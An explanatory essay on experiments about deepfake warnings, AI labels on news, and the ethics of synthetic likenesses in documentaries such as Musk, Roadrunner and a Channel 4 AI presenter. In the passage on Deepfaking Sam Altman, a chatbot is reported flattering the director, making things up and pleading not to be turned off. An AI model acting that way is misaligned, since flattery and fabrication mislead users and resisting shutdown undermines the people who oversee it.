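A viewer can read a label, believe it and still judge someone by what the video showed. Psychologists call this continued influence, meaning that information keeps affecting people's judgments after they learn it is false. The Reddit user who asked for a fake sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov was counting on this effect.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched someone confess on video. Some had first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Whether a warning undoes the impression a fake video leaves matters in practice because European law relies on disclosure to deal with deepfakes.

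### A bribe and a burger

In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local government official. It looked like secret footage from a bar, where he admitted taking a bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky made a real version with an actor, and a fake version in which software put a second actor's face over the first one's. A control group watched a third version, in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Their answers show how guilty Carter seemed without the confession.

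The specific warning said that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The general warning said only to be aware that deepfake videos exist. Both came with a short explanation of the term. Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone who knows the confession is fake and has no other evidence.

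The first experiment had 175 participants. The 100 in the control group, who saw the muffled video, gave Carter an average guilt rating of −0.40. The 75 who saw the fake after a specific warning gave him 0.87, close to "maybe yes". When asked for their reasons, 53% of the warned group said he was guilty and pointed to the video, compared with 12% of the control group. The warned group also thought him less fit for public office. Of the 75 who were warned, 52 agreed that the video was a deepfake, but they rated Carter just as guilty as the warned group as a whole did.

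The second experiment had 275 participants and added people who saw the fake without a warning. That makes it possible to calculate how much of the video's effect survived:

share remaining = (warned − control) ÷ (unwarned − control)

For the specific warning, this is (0.62 + 0.29) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29), or about 37%.

| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
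| Muffled video (control) | −0.29 | 0% |
| Fake, no warning | 2.14 | 100% |
| Fake, general warning | 0.73 | 42% |
| Fake, specific warning | 0.62 | 37% |
| Fake, either warning, and they thought it was a deepfake | 0.43 | 30% |

These percentages are rough. Only 34 people saw the fake with the specific warning, and given chance differences between that group and the control group, the true share of the effect that remained could be anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds. The reasons people gave suggest a somewhat larger share, nearly half: 86% called Carter guilty because of the video when there was no warning, compared with 47% with the specific warning and 10% in the control group. The last row of the table needs extra care, because the 47 people in it were grouped by their own answers and may have been more sceptical to begin with.

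In their third experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed 223 people in Britain a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that she had been seen eating meat. This time an AI tool generated the whole fake from a three-minute recording of the actor. The specific warning cut the share who believed the story because of the video from 87.5% to 56%. Thirty of the people who got the warning said the video was a deepfake, and half of those thirty still relied on it. The experiment had no muffled version, so the formula doesn't apply, but the pattern is much the same with a different technology and a far more trivial offence.

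A serious objection is that John Carter doesn't exist, so some participants may have judged him as they would a murderer in a film, treating the video as part of a story they had been asked to follow. Clark and Lewandowsky call this a "nested fiction" and say they can't rule it out, although nobody's written answers suggested confusion about it. The warned viewers also leaned towards thinking Carter guilty, but most were far from certain, and their rating of 0.62 falls short of "maybe yes".

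### Would it help to discredit the witness?

In a follow-up, the person in the fake video accused someone else. For *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a synthetic woman on a podcast say she had seen a local politician called Christian Whittaker driving the car. Some first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". A control group read about the crash but saw no video.

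The warning reduced the video's effect, but people who had been warned still thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did. Spearing and colleagues also gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent. The Indian-accented version was slightly more believable, though they had expected prejudice to make it less so. They suggest that British listeners could hear flaws in a synthetic British voice more easily.

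In a second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old convictions for fraud. Even when people saw the warning and heard about the fraud convictions, the video still had about half the effect it had when she was introduced as a doctor and there was no warning. The warning also reduced the video's effect less for the socialite than for the doctor, perhaps because people already gave the socialite's word less weight.

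Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation lasts because people build a mental account of an event, and a correction can leave a gap in it. Someone hit a woman with a car and drove off. If Whittaker didn't do it, the participants had no idea who did, so they kept using the only answer they had been given. The theory implies that a correction works better if it supplies another explanation. It also fits the observation that corrections often erase false impressions of a person's general character, where there is no particular event to explain.

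### Real politicians

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, tested fake videos of two real politicians, who, unlike fictional officials, had reputations to lose. Petrova (2026) describes the study in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part over a week in 2021, and each saw either a genuine speech or a fake. The fake shown to Americans had the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The one shown to Dutch participants had Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

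Participants found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians after watching them. The damage was worst among people who had supported the politicians. Straight after the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted it point by point. This lowered their belief in the video further but did not improve the politician's reputation. General tips on spotting false news had almost no effect.

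The results suggest that at least some people disliked Pelosi more without believing she had said what the fake showed. Her average rating could also have fallen because a minority believed the video and turned sharply against her, even if everyone else ignored it. But in that case the fact-check, which made people believe the video less, should also have partly restored her rating, and it didn't. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on the subject, describes another experiment in which a fake worsened attitudes to a politician although participants didn't rate it as credible.

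The Reddit user was partly right. The damage in the Pelosi and Buma experiment had largely faded by the end of the week, so their reputations were far from "done". But nobody in the experiment kept seeing the clip, the way people do when a video spreads online. American participants who saw the fake twice thought worse of Pelosi than those who saw it once, though they didn't find it any more believable.

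### Doubting what is true

Labels can also do harm by making people discount real videos. Clark and Lewandowsky put their warnings on the real video of Carter too. Without a warning, people rated his guilt at 2.18. The specific warning, which was false in this case, lowered the rating to 1.29, removing about 36% of the effect of a real confession. A false label like this could help a politician dismiss a genuine recording. The general warning lowered the rating to 1.49, although it didn't make people more likely to say the video was fake. It seems to have made them warier of the video without giving them any information about it, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such warnings at all.

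Hameleers and Marquart found something similar with an authentic political video. Calling it misinformation or disinformation made it less credible, and the effect lasted three days. Calling it that did not change what people thought about the policy in the video.

A label that accurately mentions AI has a milder effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample, 3,861 randomly selected British adults. They all read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. People who saw it were also less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it and no more worried about misinformation in general. In *The Transparency Dilemma*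 (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025), people also thought news was less credible with an AI label, whatever the topic, although the label didn't make them feel more manipulated.

Part of this loss comes from a misunderstanding. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubt such headlines even when they are true or a person wrote them, because they assume that AI did everything. Readers can also take a label on a picture to cover the text around it. In the experiment reported in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), one participant saw a credit for an AI image under a news article and concluded that "the whole article, not just the photo" was AI-generated. A viewer who made the same mistake about the nurse would read "AI-disguised face" and decide that software had written her testimony.

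### Trusting whatever has no label

If some items carry a warning, people may assume that someone has checked the rest. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and according to Mitrevska and colleagues it persists even after people hear how the labelling works. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues warn in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) that AI labels could likewise make an unlabelled fake look authentic. They didn't test this possibility, and Spearing and colleagues point to studies in which AI warnings instead lowered trust in everything.

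Viewers can reasonably trust unlabelled faces when a broadcaster labels every fake one. On a social media feed, where many fakes have no label, trusting unlabelled faces would often mislead them.

People don't much trust unlabelled pictures at present. Adena and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. Afterwards, 47% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said it was AI-generated. Crediting the agency lowered this only to 43%. Of the people who saw the labelled AI image, just 52% remembered it as AI. Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, yet this result is close to what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question.

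People who thought the picture was AI-generated rated the publisher lower, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that what people believe about a picture's origin matters more than its actual origin. They may be right, but they could assign only the pictures at random, not the beliefs, and people who already distrusted the publisher may have been quicker to suspect its photograph.

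### What should a label say?

Some labels describe how an image was made, such as "Generated using artificial intelligence," while others warn of its possible effect on viewers, such as "this could mislead people." Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI image, such as one of Donald Trump fighting off police officers or Joe Biden converting to Buddhism.

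Every label made people believe the posts less, but only modestly. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers varied), while "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned about being misled lowered belief by 0.34. When the label mentioned only AI, people were almost as willing to share or like a post as they were without it.

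The labels also differed in what people learned from them. "AI-generated" was the best at telling people how a picture was made. But participants said it also helped them judge whether the content was true, which the label doesn't indicate. Inferring that the content was false worked for these images because Wittenberg and colleagues had chosen only misleading ones, but it would be a mistake with a truthful witness in disguise. Mitrevska and colleagues write that a source label supplies "a category" and not evidence.

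The wording of a label also matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone was trying to mislead them. The narrator of the BBC's film about Alcoholics Anonymous spoke of "deepfake technology", and a viewer who caught only that phrase might have been more suspicious of the interviewees than the BBC wanted.

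A decoy needs a process label, since a harm label would encourage viewers to doubt true testimony. None of these experiments tested a more detailed process label, such as "Face disguised with AI; words her own", but research with newsrooms gives some idea of whether the extra detail would help.

### Detail, placement and timing

Trusting News, an American organisation that helps journalists earn their audiences' trust, worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms used AI for tasks such as translating and summarising, and added notes to real stories explaining how and why they had used it. According to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, 42% of readers who answered a survey said the note made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. The survey was voluntary, and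 people with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to answer it.

Trusting News also ran two controlled experiments, with 3,995 and 2,008 participants. In the first, people had more confidence in the news organisation, and were more comfortable with its note about AI use, when the note gave more detail. The fullest version explained how and why journalists had used AI and said that a person had checked the result. But confidence was highest when there was no note or when the note said that nobody had used AI. The detail mostly helped with people who already trusted the news, while those who didn't were equally unimpressed by every version.

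The type of use also mattered. Notes about transcribing interviews or analysing documents lowered trust slightly, but a note about translation made almost no difference. A decoy face is much more visible than any of these uses, so it could provoke a stronger reaction.

More than 80% of people noticed the note when it was at the side or bottom of the page, but only 44% did when they had to move the cursor over a symbol to read it. Longer notes were easier to notice. For television, this supports a caption that stays on screen, though a long one would draw attention from the witness and any subtitles. A producer could keep the caption short and put the detail in the narration.

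*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) suggests that hiding the use of AI to avoid these drawbacks is risky. Among 997 participants, a byline that named AI from the start did not significantly change how credible people found a news story. When the use of AI was hidden at first and revealed afterwards, people found both the story and its source less credible. The results are preliminary and concern written news, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that early bylines do no harm. Wang and colleagues found a small negative effect with a much larger sample. But a small loss of trust at the start is easier to accept than a larger one later, especially for a broadcaster that wants viewers to believe its next film.

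A disclosure in the closing credits resembles the late condition in Long's experiment, because viewers have already spent the film thinking they were looking at the witness. The late reveal of Maksim Lapunov's real face in *Welcome to Chechnya* is different, because viewers have known from the start that he was in disguise.

### What carries over to a disguised witness?

In the experiments on continued influence, the fakes gave false evidence about what someone had said or done. The invented sentence in the nurse's interview does the same. As in the video from Spearing and colleagues' experiments, a witness appears to accuse a third person of wrongdoing in words the witness never spoke. Viewers would probably go on suspecting the hospital director even if a caption told them that the nurse never made the accusation. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest removing or banning such fakes, because flagging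 them isn't enough.

A protective alteration leaves the testimony true, so viewers who keep relying on the nurse's words after reading that her face is a decoy are relying on good evidence. The risk to her testimony is that viewers may see "AI" and discount what she said, much as participants discounted Carter's real confession after being warned that it was fake. The 37% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how badly a decoy misleads people.

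Some false impressions could nevertheless survive the label. What follows is inference, because none of these experiments tested a labelled disguise.

The volunteer may be one victim. The fake of John Carter was a face swap, technically much like the ones in France's film. One man spoke and another man's face appeared, and participants blamed the man they could see. When a volunteer lends her face to an alcoholic, viewers see her, and an acquaintance who has read the caption might still feel that she has a drinking problem. The caption does offer another explanation, that the words belong to someone else, which should make it more effective than a bare warning if Spearing and colleagues are right about mental gaps. Already knowing the volunteer should help too, but perhaps not much, since opinions of Pelosi fell furthest among her own supporters.

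Viewers may also keep judging the witness's character by the decoy, as CBC feared. They can learn from a caption that the nurse's face is not her own, but they never see her real face, so they have nothing to replace the false one with. The accent experiment gives this some indirect support. Listeners found the same script more reliable in one synthetic voice than in the other, and the warning didn't noticeably shrink the difference. But the difference was small and may have come from flaws in the British voice rather than from any judgment of the speaker.

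Corrections often erase false impressions of a person, as Spearing and colleagues point out, which is some reason to expect a label to work too. But those corrections usually withdraw a specific claim, such as a report that a man had stolen money, whereas the label "Face digitally altered" doesn't withdraw the idea that the nurse is timid.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that turns one interview into two decoys, one with a face that people tend to find trustworthy and one with a face they don't. Only some viewers would see a caption, but all would rate how honest the speaker seemed. Dividing the gap between the two faces' ratings with the caption by the gap without it would show how much of the false impression remained. If the caption hardly narrowed the gap, producers would have to choose the face as carefully as they word the label.

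## When does a documentary's use of a synthetic likeness mislead?

A decoy face hides a witness's features without changing her story. The same software can also add images or speech, such as an interview that a businessman refused to give, a dead man reading his own email aloud, or police dragging away a woman who doesn't exist. Filmmakers often defend such material as reconstruction, meaning new images or sound that represent an event or speech no one recorded.

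Filmmakers staged reconstructions long before AI, but viewers of a crime programme can usually see that the robbers are actors. A synthetic likeness removes that clue, so the filmmaker has to supply another. The table orders seven cases by what the software generated: a person's spoken delivery, parts of a photograph, whole scenes, and a reporter.

| Work | What software made | Did the person say the words? | Who agreed? | When did people find out? |
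|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Musk* (2026) | An avatar giving an interview | Yes, elsewhere, with light edits | Not Musk, who refused an interview | When the avatar first appears |
| *Roadrunner* (2021) | Anthony Bourdain's voice | He wrote them but didn't record them | Disputed | From interviews with the director |
| *What Jennifer Did* (2024) | Parts of photographs, to a disputed extent | No speech involved | Unclear | After journalists noticed faults |
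| *Unmasking a Monster* (2026) | Aileen Wuornos's face on an actor | An actor performs them | The actor, but Wuornos is dead | From an interview with a producer |
| *Terror in the Skies* (2026) | People and places in a bomb plot | Reconstructed scenes | Performers who lent their likenesses | From the trade press before broadcast |
| Amnesty's protest images (2023) | Whole scenes | No speech involved | No real person posed | From small text on the images |
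| *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) | The presenter | Scripted for the presenter | No real presenter to ask | At the end of the programme |

### Real words, invented delivery

Alex Gibney's *Musk* is a four-hour documentary about Elon Musk. The Upcoming (2026) reports that Musk called it a hit piece before production began, refused an interview and threatened legal action against anyone who agreed to one. With lawyers' approval, Gibney used an avatar instead. AP's *Ashley St. Clair and Alex Gibney on AI and the dangers of Elon Musk* (2026) describes it as computer-generated, with AI voice syncing to deliver things Musk has said in real interviews.

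As the avatar of Musk takes shape on screen, Gibney explains in his narration that he has edited Musk's own words into "a simulated interview". The avatar also has an oversized head and exaggerated features, according to Gault (2026), in *The AI in 'Musk' Is Cringe*. Few viewers will think that Musk sat down with Gibney.

Viewers may still get a wrong idea of how Musk said things. In one scene, the animators make the avatar grin as it paraphrases his saying that the most entertaining outcome is the most likely. In another, the avatar repeats what Musk said about his daughter Vivian to the psychologist Jordan Peterson. The original video shows Musk's real face as he talks about her, and Gault found that he learned more from every quotation in its original setting. Strong (2026), in a review of *Musk*, thought the film was damning but its central device was a "flimsy" gimmick.

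The light edits to Musk's words matter more than the grin. The avatar delivers a shortened sentence as if Musk had said it that way, without the ellipsis a newspaper could use to mark the cut. The meaning of an answer can also change when it follows a different question or a new accusation. Gibney could have dealt with both problems by showing the date and source of each quotation on screen, so that viewers could look it up.

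Musk's refusal doesn't make the avatar dishonest. If critics needed permission to quote powerful people, there would be very little criticism of them. But someone who agrees to an interview can object to a misleading question or clarify an answer. Musk couldn't, so Gibney had a greater duty to quote him accurately.

Morgan Neville's *Roadrunner* misleads viewers more, although it shows them less invented material. The film is about the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, who killed himself in 2018. Neville used software to imitate Bourdain's voice for a few lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded. In one scene, the artist David Choe starts reading aloud an email from Bourdain, and then the synthetic voice takes over for the line in which Bourdain asks Choe whether he is happy.

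The film didn't tell viewers that the voice was synthetic. Neville revealed it in interviews when the film came out in 2021, and told *The New Yorker* that viewers probably wouldn't be able to identify the other synthetic lines. He called the method a modern storytelling technique that brought Bourdain's words to life, and said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor. Ottavia Busia, from whom Bourdain had separated, publicly denied being the one who said Bourdain would have been fine with it.

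Neville's best defence is that the words were Bourdain's own, and that documentaries have long had actors read letters aloud. But viewers who hear an actor know the pauses and the sadness are an interpretation, while viewers of *Roadrunner* had reason to think they were hearing Bourdain's own tone of voice. The software's delivery therefore looked like evidence of his state of mind before he died, which is the film's main question. Neville could have avoided this by letting Choe, who was already reading the email, finish it.

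Consent from the estate wouldn't have corrected that mistake. The director Haley Watson had a similar problem with a living subject, Jaime, who had written diary entries before transitioning and taking hormones, which changed their voice. Watson used AI to recreate the earlier voice for the entries. The Producers Guild of America (2025) quotes her as saying that Jaime was involved throughout. Jaime could say whether a reading sounded too cheerful or too bleak, which no one could do for Bourdain with the same authority. Viewers would still need to know that the voice wasn't an old recording.

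### Photographs that someone has changed

Netflix's *What Jennifer Did* is about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian convicted over an attack on her parents that killed her mother. The film shows photographs of a smiling Pan while a friend describes how happy and confident she was. In April 2024 the news site Futurism pointed out misshapen hands and other faults typical of AI images. Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive producer, told the *Toronto Star* that the photographs were real and that the filmmakers had left Pan unchanged, altering only the background to protect whoever supplied the pictures.

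If Grimaldi's account is complete, this was a protective alteration. His account doesn't easily explain the faults, since some were on Pan's own body. But software that sharpens a poor photograph can also distort fingers, so the faults don't prove that anyone generated the pictures from nothing. How much the software changed remains in dispute.

The filmmakers should have disclosed the change in either case. A caption such as "Background altered to protect a source" would have protected the source just as well. Without one, viewers who noticed the hands could not tell whether the filmmakers had disguised the living room or invented the smile, which the film used as evidence. Disclosing the change in advance would also have been more credible than explaining it after people started asking questions.

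Ava DuVernay's *14th* changes photographs more openly, using AI in one montage to make the people in historical pictures move. Many of them are schoolchildren or members of Black social clubs. The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest* (2026) calls the effect "ghoulish" and argues that DuVernay could have staged the scenes with actors or left the photographs still. Most viewers know that the movement in a century-old photograph has been added, so this objection is more about taste and respect than deception. Deception would become an issue if the software gave someone a frightened glance and the narration then relied on it.

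### Scenes no one filmed

In the true-crime series *Unmasking a Monster: Aileen Wuornos*, the English actor Morag Peacock plays Wuornos, a serial killer whom Florida executed in 2002. An "AI mask tool" replaces Peacock's face with an approximation of Wuornos's. This reverses the method of *Welcome to Chechnya*, because Wuornos appears to do what Peacock did.

The executive producer, Stephen Dost, says the team followed an "ethical roadmap" and didn't use the tool where they couldn't get consent. The A.V. Club's *ID to put the "AI" in "Aileen Wuornos"* (2026) points out that Wuornos can't have consented. Peacock accepted the job, but she could consent only to the use of her own performance.

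Dost says he used the tool because viewers can see in Wuornos's face the suffering and abuse she went through, and "read" the story of her life there. That may be true of a photograph of her, but in these scenes the expressions come from Peacock and the features from software that had "very limited" archive footage to imitate. The best reason to worry about the tool is that viewers may think they have seen Wuornos's pain when they have seen an actor's interpretation of it. Charlize Theron also transformed herself to play Wuornos in the film *Monster* (2003), but audiences knew they were watching Theron in a drama. A documentary that cuts between archive footage and a near-perfect likeness needs a caption on every reconstructed scene, because most viewers won't see an interview with a producer.

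ITV took more care to make its reconstructions look different. *Terror in the Skies: The Liquid Bomb Plot*, shown on 26 July 2026, is about a 2006 plan to blow up transatlantic airliners. Creamer (2026) reports in *ITV Exposure doc to use AI for drama recon* that the company Twinnin recruited performers who agreed to the use of their likenesses and would receive an end credit. An AI artist then changed their faces and builds to make "stylised characters". Software also reconstructed places too dangerous or remote to film, including the region of Pakistan where al-Qaeda had run training camps.

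Tim Maynard, the senior producer and director, wanted an impressionistic style that viewers could distinguish from both archive footage and conventional drama. Like the soft halo in *Welcome to Chechnya*, a visible style remains visible when someone cuts a clip from the film. But it works only if viewers recognise it, and AI images can look stylised to one person and merely well lit to another. Getting the performers' consent and crediting them at the end is fair to them, but it doesn't tell viewers which details of the plot came from evidence.

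Those details are the main risk in any reconstruction. A director who films actors has to choose the furniture and where everyone stands, and may check those choices against court records. Software fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. If a scene shows a plotter hesitating over a bottle of chemicals, viewers may conclude that he had doubts, even though there was no evidence of any. Natalie Hill, the executive producer, says her team wrote its own guidelines and that editorial judgment and human oversight remain essential. Here, that would mean being able to source every detail that affects how viewers judge a real person.

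There is a reasonable case for reconstructing events that no one could film, and it is strongest when no pictures exist. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford centre, argues that AI can extend what filmmakers represent responsibly, "allowing history to be visualized where silence once stood", and that some historical series have become too expensive to make by traditional methods.

In 2023 Amnesty International marked the second anniversary of the 2021 protests in Colombia by posting AI images on social media, although plenty of real pictures existed. One showed police dragging away a young woman draped in the national flag. Amnesty labelled the images as AI-generated in small text. Critics noticed that the flag's stripes were in the wrong order and the uniforms were out of date. Amnesty said it had used AI to protect protesters from state retribution, but removed the images so that the argument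 about them wouldn't distract from the victims. The Colombian photojournalist Juancho Torres asked what credibility an organisation has left once it starts publishing such pictures.

Amnesty was right to want to protect protesters, but it didn't need these pictures to do so. It could have used a photograph of a real arrest and blurred the woman's face or replaced it with a decoy, and the picture would still have shown that police dragged someone away. An image made from a prompt protects everyone only because it doesn't record a real event. The label was accurate, so attentive viewers weren't deceived about how Amnesty had made the image, but they might still have believed that it showed how a particular arrest had looked. The image also gave people who deny the abuses a fake to point to, which is a serious problem for a human rights organisation whose influence depends on its evidence.

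### A reporter who wasn't there

In October 2025 Channel 4's current affairs series *Dispatches* broadcast *Will AI Take My Job?*, presented by what appeared to be a young woman reporting from various locations. At the end the presenter told viewers that she didn't exist, that AI had generated her face and voice, and that she had never been on location. Louisa Compton, Channel 4's head of news and current affairs, said the channel wouldn't make a habit of using an AI presenter. She called it a stunt that showed how easily programmes could fool audiences with material that viewers couldn't verify.

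Until the reveal, the programme deceived its viewers by any ordinary standard. They believed a reporter had gone to places and seen things, and Channel 4 intended them to believe it. The defence is that the deception was short and that the programme's purpose was to correct it. Psychologists sometimes mislead study participants in a similar way and then tell them the truth.

A psychologist can make sure that everyone hears the explanation, but a broadcaster can't, because some people switch off early and others see only a clip. The experiment on hidden AI in written news suggests that late disclosure also reduces trust. If Channel 4 had revealed that the presenter was synthetic after five minutes, then used her to explain how it had made her, the demonstration would have worked just as well and left far fewer people with a false belief.

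### What archival producers ask of filmmakers

Archival producers find and license the old footage, photographs and recordings that documentaries use. A group of them, worried about generative AI, formed the Archival Producers Alliance. In their founding letter, *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, they objected to AI-generated historical voices that lead viewers to think "they are hearing authentic primary sources", and to filmmakers generating "historical" images when they could look for real ones.

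The Archival Producers Alliance released guidelines in September 2024 at the Camden International Film Festival. *Is There an Ethical Path for GenAI in Documentaries?* describes them as the first for the whole documentary industry. The Alliance says they cover the value of primary sources (original records, such as letters or news film), transparency, legal considerations, and the ethics of creating human simulations.

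The guidelines put original material first and warn against altering it in ways that change its meaning and could mislead the audience. An early draft, quoted in DIYPhotography's *Documentary producers make guidelines for AI use*, has almost the same wording. According to PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, members of a production team have to be open about generated material both with one another, so that an editor doesn't mistake it for archival material, and with viewers. The Alliance's co-director Petrucelli told Nieman Lab that transparency is "the cornerstone". The guidelines are voluntary, and they leave filmmakers to judge in each case when an alteration becomes misleading.

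*Roadrunner* came out three years before the guidelines, but it almost exactly matches the case in the founding letter. Neville had a primary source, the email, and could have shown it on screen. Instead, he used a synthetic voice that viewers would take for a recording, and he didn't tell them it was synthetic. The guidelines also treat simulating a person as a separate ethical matter, and the disagreement over who had approved the voice counts against him on that point.

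*Musk* does well on transparency with viewers, because Gibney explains the avatar as it appears. It does less well on primary sources, because the avatar replaces many clips of interviews that exist on video. Gault's complaint that the interviews are more revealing than the avatar supports the Alliance's first principle. Gibney told AP that he wanted to convey the "unreality" of Musk's narrative, which ordinary clips wouldn't do. That justifies having an avatar in the film, but not replacing so many of the clips with it. The light edits cross the Alliance's line if any of them changed what Musk meant, which can only be checked by comparing them with the originals.

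### How viewers react to a recreated dead person

In a small experiment for a doctoral thesis at the University of Surrey, Bötel-Azzinnaro (*No Anchor, No Trust*, 2025) made and compared two versions of a short documentary about life and death in Antarctica, one filmed and one synthetic. The film centres on Rodney Marks, an Australian astrophysicist who died in unexplained circumstances at the South Pole in 2000. Three scientists who had worked there tell the story, and both versions use the same voiceover.

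The filmed version used conventional pictures and music by human performers. The synthetic version used AI tools to generate movement and surroundings from real photographs and to compose the music, and it included two AI reconstructions of a dead person. Bötel-Azzinnaro randomly assigned 41 people to the filmed version and 34 to the synthetic one, without telling them which they were watching, and all 75 answered the same questions afterwards.

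The share of viewers reporting high trust was 20 percentage points lower for the synthetic film than for the filmed version, and the share reporting low trust was about twice as large. Viewers forgave technical flaws in the filmed version and even took them as signs of authenticity, but they took oddities in the synthetic version as signs that it was unreal. The reconstructions of the dead person made viewers feel emotionally closer but ethically uncomfortable, which Bötel-Azzinnaro calls the "empathy–ethics paradox". Participants broadly accepted using AI to recreate places if the filmmaker was open about it, but most rejected recreating the dead.

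These results are suggestive at best. If about half of each group reported high trust, a 20-point gap between groups this small has a margin of error of more than 20 points either way, so chance could explain it. Bötel-Azzinnaro compared percentages and averages without a significance test. The study also recruited some participants through LinkedIn and other professional networks, and the films differed in music as well as pictures. Participants did not know which film they had seen, so the lower trust was a reaction to how the synthetic film looked and sounded, not to a label.

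The mixed reaction to the dead person is still worth taking seriously, because it came partly from people's written comments and fits the objections to Bourdain's voice and the moving photographs in *14th*. It also shows why feeling close to someone is a poor test of whether a reconstruction is justified. Dost hopes viewers will feel they understand Wuornos better, and they may well, but an invented face can produce that feeling whether or not they have learned anything true about her.

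Bötel-Azzinnaro proposes the name "Inference Journalism" for films that openly use AI to reconstruct people, places or events from real traces such as photographs and recordings. A familiar name could help viewers, as the word "reconstruction" does on a crime programme. But viewers would also need to be told which parts are traces and which are inference, or they would learn little more from the name than from a notice that "some images have been digitally altered".

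### The case for inventing openly

Some filmmakers deliberately mislead their audiences and then show them how they did it. *09/05/1982*, by the Colombian directors Jorge Caballero and Camilo Restrepo, looks like a damaged film reel from 1982. It mixes everyday scenes with glimpses of violence on 9 May of that year. The violence is fictional, and AI generated the images. The directors added scratches, used rough sound from Restrepo's earlier films, and trained a voice model, with the speaker's permission, to give the narrator an official tone.

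In *Architectures of Honest Forgery*, Caballero told Hernández Moreno that "in its dishonesty, it is a film that is honest", because it reveals its own construction and doesn't leave viewers wondering whether it deceived them. *The Visible Trap*, a review in the Argentine magazine Caligari, adds that the flaws in the pictures work as clues.

The best argument for open invention is that it teaches viewers how little the look of archive footage proves. Almost everyone agrees that such footage can mislead, but forgets this when watching a scratched reel. Viewers who trust the scratches and then learn that there was no camera will remember the lesson, which a label at the beginning would spoil. The argument also answers people who call any synthetic material in a documentary a betrayal of the audience, because this film leaves viewers with fewer false beliefs about archives than they had before.

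Open invention can protect people too. *The End of Times* (2026), by Bibiana Rojas Gómez and Juan David Cárdenas, uses more than 70 hours of home videos from Cárdenas's family. Its narrator, Salome, is partly fictional. According to Business Doc Europe's interview with the directors, they built her from real anecdotes about cousins who moved to Canada or suffered from depression. A composite narrator can talk about depression without exposing any one cousin's illness. The directors also gave the AI deliberately absurd prompts, and figures such as Kurt Cobain and Margaret Thatcher appear in the family's world, so viewers don't need a caption to know that those scenes are invented.

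The method depends on viewers reaching the reveal. Festival audiences usually do, but people online may see only thirty seconds of "1982 footage" with no explanation. Documentary magazine's column *The Synthesis* warns that OpenAI's video app Sora 2 has brought "the collapse between irony and information" into the mainstream. Colombia has had real massacres, and a clip of an invented one could mislead people about that history or help someone dismiss a genuine recording. A mark that stays on screen would reduce this risk, but it would also weaken the illusion.

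It works less well still when the invention concerns a real person. In *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025), the director Adam Bhala Lough spent months trying to interview the head of OpenAI and then, as anlen and Cizek recount, had a chatbot made in his image. Unlike Gibney's avatar, "Sam Bot" produces its own lines. Fortune (2026) describes it flattering Lough, making things up and pleading with him not to turn it off. The film can teach viewers a lot about chatbots and how people become attached to them, but not what Altman thinks. A viewer who leaves feeling she knows him better has been misled, however open Lough was about the bot. In *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026*, anlen and Cizek list as a warning sign the similar promise that AI gives new access to the wisdom of a beloved cultural figure.

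Marc Isaacs set his film *Synthetic Sincerity* in a fictional AI laboratory staffed by real researchers, and chose not to tell viewers which parts are fictional and which are AI-generated. One character is an AI version of the Romanian actor Ilinca Manolache, who was happy to take part, and Isaacs typed the character's words. The film also presents what appears to be an AI version of Ablikim Rahman, a Uyghur chef and political refugee, but Isaacs explained in *Can AI—or documentary—get us closer to human authenticity?* that he altered real footage of Rahman to look synthetic.

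Isaacs says he wants audiences to think about what happens when they respond emotionally to people who don't exist, and that he isn't trying to distort facts. Sight and Sound's *Synthetic Sincerity review* (2026) notes that the film sometimes shows how it was made. But when his interviewers asked what is left if people question everything, he said the thought scared and intrigued him.

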